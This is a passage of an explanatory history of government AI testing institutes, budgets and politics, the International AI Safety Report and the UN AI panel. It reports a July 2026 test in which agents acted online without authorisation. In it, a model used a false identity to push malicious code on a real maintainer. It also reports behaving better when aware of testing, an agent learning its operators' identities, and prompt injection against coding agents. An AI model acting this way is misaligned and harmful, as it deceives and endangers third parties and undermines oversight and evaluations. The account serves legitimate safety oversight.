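The institute did some of its most convincing work without early access to any model. In one study of political persuasion, published in *Science* and involving over 76,000 participants, larger models were better at changing people's minds, and special training helped even more than size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. University researchers could have run such a study, though few could have afforded one so large.

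### The test of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026 the institute had AI agents attempt two hacking challenges 122 times in total. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its technical paper, which records 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a real open-source software project. It opened an account under a false identity and tried to get the project's maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a government test, to accept malicious code. None of the attempts worked, and the institute knows of no harm.

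The AI Security Institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and turned off some of the models' safety filters. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute uses such permissive conditions to find out what models could do in the hands of an attacker. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. It stopped the tests when it discovered the activity. The Record reports that the institute accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the incident, but found signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" more severe than it had expected.

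Anthropic's first response was a mild call for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, distinguishes this case from three others in which Claude models had reached the internet because of someone's mistake. In October the company was harsher, calling its product's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

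At first nobody knew whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. A model that believes it is playing a game may do things it would otherwise refuse. The AI Security Institute therefore replayed the situation in a simulation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. These results make it much less likely that the model attacked only because it thought the targets weren't real. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the test, as Apollo had suspected of its own results with o3.

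The institute's staff had some warning in April that agents were hard to contain, when one they had put in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. In October they announced tighter security for their tests and acknowledged that work remained. They had also turned the July incident into a simulated test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

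Members of Parliament had trouble getting to question the institute that summer. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complains that the committee asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when it was offered a date during a recess. The committee wanted evidence about AI and jobs, which is not the institute's main subject, but the episode shows that the institute works for ministers. The Office of Technology Assessment worked for legislators, and probably could not have made a committee chair wait two months.

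### The American institute and its three names

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST develops measurements and technical standards, including those for encryption, and has little power to compel anyone. Companies are used to working with it, which made it well suited to voluntary testing. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, became the institute's head of AI safety. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude before release.

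The institute continued under Donald Trump, but in 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff kept testing models and went on to complete more than 40 evaluations. They also published assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, which suited an administration that wanted to stay ahead of China.

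In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the centre announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, then took the announcement down on White House instructions.

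In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the order strengthened those who wanted security officials to have more say over models. Some of their colleagues complained that it gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. The centre kept testing models for the government.

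The instruction evidently still allowed findings favourable to American companies to appear, at least on a British website. In July the British institute published an assessment it had carried out with the American centre, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the best American models at hacking.

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. At the end of September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. He preferred "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

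In October a plan emerged to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report, adds that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. By November two former officials were telling reporters that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The head of NIST was then also the centre's acting director.

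### Why the budget comparisons differ

The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding. Both comparisons are reasonable. The British budget of £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, or nearly nine times $10 million. The American centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Counting half of the loan brings its funding this year to $15 million, and the British budget is 5.9 times that.

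A third comparison, from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), is less useful because its two figures cover different periods. The article gives £360 million of government backing for the British institute, which is more than five years' funding at the current rate, and $10 million for the American centre for the year. The resulting ratio of 48 to 1 therefore overstates the difference in annual funding.

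The gap between British and American funding will probably grow. In its October Budget the British government promised the institute another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's annual budget will depend on how many years the £120 million has to last. If it were spread over three years, the budget would rise to £106 million a year, about 14 times the American allocation.

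A bill before the US Congress would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Neither had passed by the summer. Some members of Congress have also discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and may not welcome findings that hold business back.

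### Should the testers work for the White House?

The events of June support the case of those who want the testers closer to the president. That month the administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fall had been briefed on the technology, and his staff had apparently tested a model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, this had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. A unit several levels down in the Commerce Department is easily left out of such decisions. Experts who work in the White House might be able to take part in them, and might get more money.

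A White House official gave a similar reason for moving the three officials, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The British institute is also close to the head of government. Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's supporters count this among its strengths.

Critics fear that political staff could change or withhold inconvenient findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on civil liberties, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. As a civilian body, the testing centre used to share its findings with other researchers. Security agencies rarely do, and the public can't object to a report being withheld if it doesn't know the report exists.

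The critics have the better case as long as the arrangement stays informal. There is no published rule on whether the White House may alter a finding, or on what grounds it may dismiss a director. The White House has already halted publication and removed one director within a week. The Office of Technology Assessment worked even more closely with politicians, but each party held half the seats on its board, and it published its reports. British ministers could probably silence their institute in much the same way as the White House, since no statute protects it, but so far they have chosen not to.

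OpenAI asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and its policy chief praised the centre's technical skill. A company that must deal with some part of the government may well prefer engineers it knows to security officials who could block a release. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by anyone would slow companies down.

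For now the administration relies on the companies' promises. Six of them signed an agreement at the White House in September, committing to internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their own boards. Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Soon afterwards he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new group to coordinate AI policy. The government has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises, though the centre would be an obvious choice for the job.

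### Britain tests other countries' models

The British institute's money cannot buy access to models that American companies or their government want to keep in the United States. American companies own all the leading Western models, including those of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. For a while this hardly seemed to matter. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

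The American restrictions in June unsettled testing institutes elsewhere, and delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked the United States to share relevant information before imposing such restrictions again. Kim Myuhng-joo, who runs South Korea's institute, described this to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

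On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told Byrne's committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

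Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain new models until American officials had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

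A fair argument for such a policy is that if a new model can find unknown weaknesses in software, a government has reason to repair its own computers before anyone else, even an ally, learns of them. The request is also only for a delay. But pre-deployment testing is useful mainly in the few weeks before a release, when a company can still change its plans. If the American review takes up those weeks, the British testers will see the model when everyone else does. They may also have to wait for a much smaller team in Washington to finish.

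Each of the two decisions from Cairncross's office makes the other more harmful. The public learns nothing from an American centre that sees every model but may not publish, and a British institute that may publish has less to report if it sees the models late.

The news was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was in New York that week to propose that the institute take a leading part in international AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the request and said the institute was still working closely with the American government and both companies. The extra £120 million followed a month later.

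Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks the problem will get worse because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he calls any British strategy that relies on the British testing institute for more than another two years "unserious". That seems too harsh, because companies have used the institute's work to fix their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both credit it, but not the American centre, in documents about their 2026 releases. A company that values free expert criticism has a reason to argue for British access, if its government will listen.

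The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By testing such models, it can therefore examine roughly what the best models could do half a year before. This would help the government prepare for what criminals may soon be able to use, but it gives no early warning about the newest systems.

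### Germany and China

Several other countries, including Japan, Canada, France, India, Singapore and Australia, have created institutes, and many of them belong to an international network. Germany decided to set up its own in June 2026. At the end of that month, it issued a joint statement with Britain about working together on the risks of advanced AI. The German government had not yet decided what the institute would cover or what legal form it would take.

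An institute's legal form may decide how long its independence lasts. A minister can rename a unit inside a ministry, or stop its reports, with a single instruction, as happened in Washington. A body with its own statute is harder to interfere with but slower to create. Germany has used a third arrangement for its parliament's technology assessment office, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs under contract. This protects the analysts from day-to-day politics, though a contractor might find it harder to obtain secret information or an unreleased model.

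A German institute would have to avoid duplicating the European Union's AI Office. European law lets that office demand information about the most capable general-purpose models and test them, powers that the British and American institutes lack. The office has far fewer technical specialists than the London institute, so Germany could usefully supply some. But these powers have not so far guaranteed Europeans early access to models. Bloomberg reported in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency had not received Mythos 5.1.

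The China AI Safety and Development Association is often listed with government testing institutes, but it is rather different from the others. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank for telecommunications. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who studied it for the Carnegie Endowment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), found that its main purpose was to represent China in discussions with other countries. Its members do research and test models, but the association seemed to have little staff or money of its own.

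A different part of the Chinese state handles compulsory testing. Companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which pays close attention to political content. The regulator can keep a product off the market, which no Western testing institute can do. Foreign scientists who want to discuss the loss of control over AI usually meet the association's members instead, who cannot block a product.

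## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

The British and American institutes report to their own governments, and other governments, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, have no special reason to trust either. Proposals for a body that many countries could rely on are older than the institutes. Most borrow the name of a respected organisation, as in "CERN for AI", "IAEA for AI" and "IPCC for AI". CERN does joint research, the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, and the IPCC assesses evidence on climate change.

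### Three borrowed names

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest accelerators alone. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for an AI equivalent in the *New York Times* in 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small for the field's hardest problems and companies cared too much about their next product. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since suggested something similar for the last steps towards general AI, so that companies would not race each other to complete them.

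CERN's physicists had no commercial rivals, however. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), five American technology companies were investing about $650 billion a year in early 2026. That is several hundred times CERN's annual budget. A joint laboratory could do research that companies neglect, but it would struggle to build the most capable systems.

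The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need a similar agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he favoured the idea. But nuclear inspectors can count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it. An AI inspectorate would probably have to count chips and data centres instead, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's sample treaty. Like the IAEA, it would also depend on governments letting its inspectors in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later.

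The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells governments what scientists know about the climate. France and Canada announced a similar panel for AI in 2018. The United States resisted, and by 2020 the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, a looser set of working groups with 15 founding members. The partnership later merged into the OECD's work on AI. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, revived the idea in the *Financial Times*. About a week later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

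Governments have gone further with this model than with the other two. It is also the cheapest and least demanding, since they do not have to pay for a laboratory or admit inspectors.

### How the climate panel works

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and the panel's elected leaders choose authors from them. These unpaid authors review published research and write a draft. Other experts comment on the draft, then experts and governments comment on a revised version. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

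Each report has a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line and by consensus. The authors are in the room to reject any wording that the evidence does not support. A government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary afterwards. But delegates can also remove material they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the longer report kept the material.

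A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, which is too slow for AI. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would grow about a millionfold in six years. At METR's original estimate of seven months, they would still grow more than a thousandfold. Neither trend can be relied on to last that long, but a panel that began a six-year cycle in December 2020 would have planned its work two years before ChatGPT's release and would publish in December 2026.

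The other difference is that companies hold much of the best evidence about AI. Climate scientists use thermometers, ice cores and satellites that mostly belong to governments and universities, so an oil company could keep its own research secret but couldn't stop them from measuring the temperature. An AI panel that only reviews published work sees what companies have chosen to publish, plus whatever outsiders can find out for themselves.

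### The report that began at Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain announced that Yoshua Bengio would chair a report for the attending countries on the state of the science. An interim version by 75 experts came out in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit.

That autumn Bengio's team issued two shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The first, in October, mainly covered new abilities and their risks. Bengio and 68 co-authors (2025) assessed technical safeguards in the second, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, they found that the number of companies with a policy for managing serious risks had more than doubled that year, but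 that nobody could be sure how well the policies worked. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi, and was the team's fifth publication in 21 months.

The report is produced this quickly partly because governments do not have to approve it line by line. More than 30 people write the text. Specialists check early drafts, and then a full draft goes to companies, campaign groups, senior researchers and an advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments nominate the panel's members, who can comment on the draft but not veto it. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility.

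The drawback is that no government has committed itself to any sentence of the report. The United States backed the 2025 edition. It commented on drafts of the next one but declined to back it, and the advisory panel no longer lists an American representative. The report came out anyway, whereas under the IPCC's consensus rule, one unwilling government can delay a summary for days or weaken it.

Britain still has a good deal of influence over the project. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the British AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The Crown owns the copyright. A British minister could probably end the series by withdrawing the AI Security Institute's staff, though there is no sign that any minister has tried to change a finding.

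Many of the contributors appear earlier in this history. Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich were senior advisers, a researcher from Apollo Research helped write the 2026 edition, and Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both formerly of Bostrom's institute, commented on it. Bengio also recruited people with dissenting views, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect society to absorb AI fairly slowly, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has published some of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth.

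Their disagreements are easiest to see on the subject of jobs. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues present both views without averaging them or choosing between them. According to the early evidence they cite, AI had not affected total employment, but employers seemed to want fewer beginners in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

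This is honest, but it doesn't help a finance minister decide how much to set aside for unemployment benefits. The 2026 edition offers a little more on the pace of AI progress, including expert forecasts and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to rapid acceleration. A minister can at least check a plan against all four scenarios.

Even an annual report goes out of date quickly. In their February report, Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 and judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to permanently escape human control. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but anyone relying on the report would have wanted an update.

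### Forty members and two votes against

The United Nations panel has a broader mandate and many more governments behind it. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces it to a recommendation by the secretary-general's advisory body on AI. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, an agreement on digital technology, governments promised to create the panel. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which the panel presents its annual report.

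More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026. This time the United States asked for a vote. According to the United Nations record, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all supported the appointments. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

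Lauren Lovelace of the American mission called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. That is hard to defend as a description of the panel's powers, because its members summarise research, may not prescribe policy and must leave out military uses. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what could follow. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed a climate treaty two years later. Many supporters of the AI panel would like something similar to happen.

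The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and has campaigned against online disinformation. The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and include two Americans and two Chinese. They serve as individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have helped fund the panel's work. A week after the first report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in *Tech Policy Press* that it did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel. Their criticism has some basis. The report lists the members' countries but not their employers, although one member, Joëlle Barral, works for Google DeepMind and another, Silvio Savarese,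 is the chief scientist of Salesforce. A technical panel needs people who know how companies build AI, but readers should be able to see which members work for those companies.

### What the panel found

Ressa and Bengio released the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after the panel first met. It sorts its findings into seven domains, two of which, AI science and governance, describe problems with measurement. Between January 2025 and spring 2026, the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19 to 88 per cent, and researchers are running out of tests that can tell the best models apart. Governments and companies use more than 40 kinds of rules, standards and promises to manage AI, but rarely check whether they work.

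The panel finds that in science, health, education and farming, AI helps most where people are ready to act on its results. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and thousands kept their sight because existing clinics could treat them. In an experiment in Turkey, some secondary school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. They did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127 per cent and avoided most of the harm to test results.

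The panel's economic findings are less certain. It cites estimates of AI's contribution to productivity that differ by at least a factor of ten, and it cannot yet say whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy.

On security, the panel reports that attackers could make popular coding agents run harmful commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code. The same domain covers AI's growing use of energy and water, for which there is no standard measure. On democracy, the panel relies partly on the British institute's large study of political persuasion, and warns that false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

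The remaining domain, on culture and children, includes some of the material least familiar from other reports. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but companies build AI for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also cites an estimate that people have used AI to make sexual images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries.

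Most of these findings were already available to anyone who followed the research, but the panel is useful because few governments follow it. According to a UN count the panel cites, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

The panel's work contains small mistakes that reflect how quickly it was done. The main text gives 1.2 per cent a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth, but a footnote describes the same figure as productivity growth overall, which would include growth unrelated to AI. The panel also misnames the Global Partnership on AI as a "general purpose AI partnership". The IPCC's reviewers would very likely have caught these mistakes, though the panel is supposed to consult outside experts more widely next.

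A larger problem is how the UN panel interprets two employment studies, which show the same contrast between young Americans and Danish workers that the third AI100 panel reported. The UN panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the studies also used different methods, which could give different answers even in the same country. The American researchers used payroll records to compare young workers across occupations, while the Danish researchers looked at what happened to workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots.

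The UN panel has no better access to companies than any other reader of their publications, and it can only ask for more. Its account of how AI finds weaknesses in software comes largely from what Anthropic and Mozilla have published about Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel acknowledges this problem in general terms, writing that even government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to share.

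### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled an hour on the first morning for the panel's report, which delegates had had less than a week to read.

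Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Guterres, who was under no such restriction, told governments not to wait when the report came out (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). This division of labour is sensible, but it means the panel depends on somebody else to turn its findings into a proposal.

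The governments in Geneva adopted no rules. The two ambassadors who chaired the meeting later published a summary of its main themes, such as closing the gap between rich and poor countries and protecting children. In the consultations beforehand, governments had given top priority to building their own expertise, while most other groups had given it to safety. A government that cannot examine an AI system has good reason to start with expertise. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

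Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI. Others found it abstract and could not see what would happen next.

The panel will present its next annual report at a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Before then, it plans to publish shorter briefs on subjects that may include the environment, child safety and whether existing rules work. The General Assembly has so far approved no dialogues after the one in New York, but the panel's members serve until 2029. Unless the Assembly approves more, the panel will have no dialogue to report to for the last year and a half of their terms.

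### The evidence dilemma

Both reports centre on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", which is that AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for proof, AI may already have caused harm. The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, with more emphasis on how fast the technology changes while researchers are studying it.

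A made-up example shows when waiting is the worse mistake. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing £1 billion. The chance of the disaster is either 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, and researchers need two years to find out which.

The safeguard costs £10 million a year. If the risk is high, it prevents £50 million of expected damage a year, so waiting two years loses a net £80 million. If the risk is low, it prevents only £1 million a year, so adopting it two years early wastes £18 million. On these figures, the government should adopt the safeguard at once if it thinks there is more than about an 18 per cent chance that the risk is high, even if it has no proof and thinks the risk is probably low.

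However, this assumes that the government drops the safeguard as soon as the research shows it to be useless. If the safeguard stays in force for ten years, the waste rises to £90 million. Acting at once then makes sense only if the high risk is at least slightly more likely than not. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it is therefore much easier to justify on weak evidence than a permanent one.

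Real decisions are harder because nobody knows the probabilities, and there is no sensible way to put a number on the harm of a permanent catastrophe. Companies can also prolong the uncertainty, since they hold much of the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments should start with rules that reveal evidence, such as requirements to document systems and report incidents. Such rules do not settle how dangerous AI is, but they make evidence available sooner, and they impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. I expect most people on either side of the argument about extinction would gain something from them.

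### One chair, two reports

The two reports overlap a good deal in people and subjects. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, and Balaraman Ravindran, a panel member, were among the co-authors of the safety report's November 2025 update. Both reports cover jobs, biological weapons, cyber-attacks, deepfakes and people's growing reliance on AI.

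Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that international bodies were converging on the same risks, partly because of these reports. They were right, but this agreement is weak evidence that the reports are correct. The United Nations panel cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma and for several of its statements about deception and loss of control. The two reports also share a chair, some advisers and many sources, so they could easily make the same mistake.

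The two reports overlap less than this suggests. The 2025 safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but Bengio's team dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN panel. The safety report examines those risks in far more detail, with about 150 pages before its references. The UN report is much shorter and also covers benefits, human rights and languages. The safety report is more useful to an official who wants to know how well safeguards against biological misuse work, and the UN report to one deciding whether to buy AI for rural clinics.

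Having two reports also protects the work, because a single government is unlikely to be able to end both. Britain could stop supporting one, and the General Assembly could let the other lapse in 2029. The main drawback is that two reports take up more of the time of a fairly small group of experts, especially Bengio.

### The network of institutes

The experts who write the two reports do not test AI models themselves. Government institutes do that, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

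The members mostly compare their methods. Two institutes can give the same model the same test and get different scores because they word the questions differently or allow different numbers of attempts, and their governments may then draw opposite conclusions. In a joint exercise published in June 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the marking done by AI models. An institute in London or Washington would have had trouble doing this alone, because native speakers are needed to judge whether a translated answer is dangerous.

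The network cannot require a company to hand over a model or require a member to share one, as the American restrictions of June 2026 showed.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names that year. The new name is a fair description of what the members do together, but the UN panel was still calling it the AI Safety Institutes Network in July 2026.
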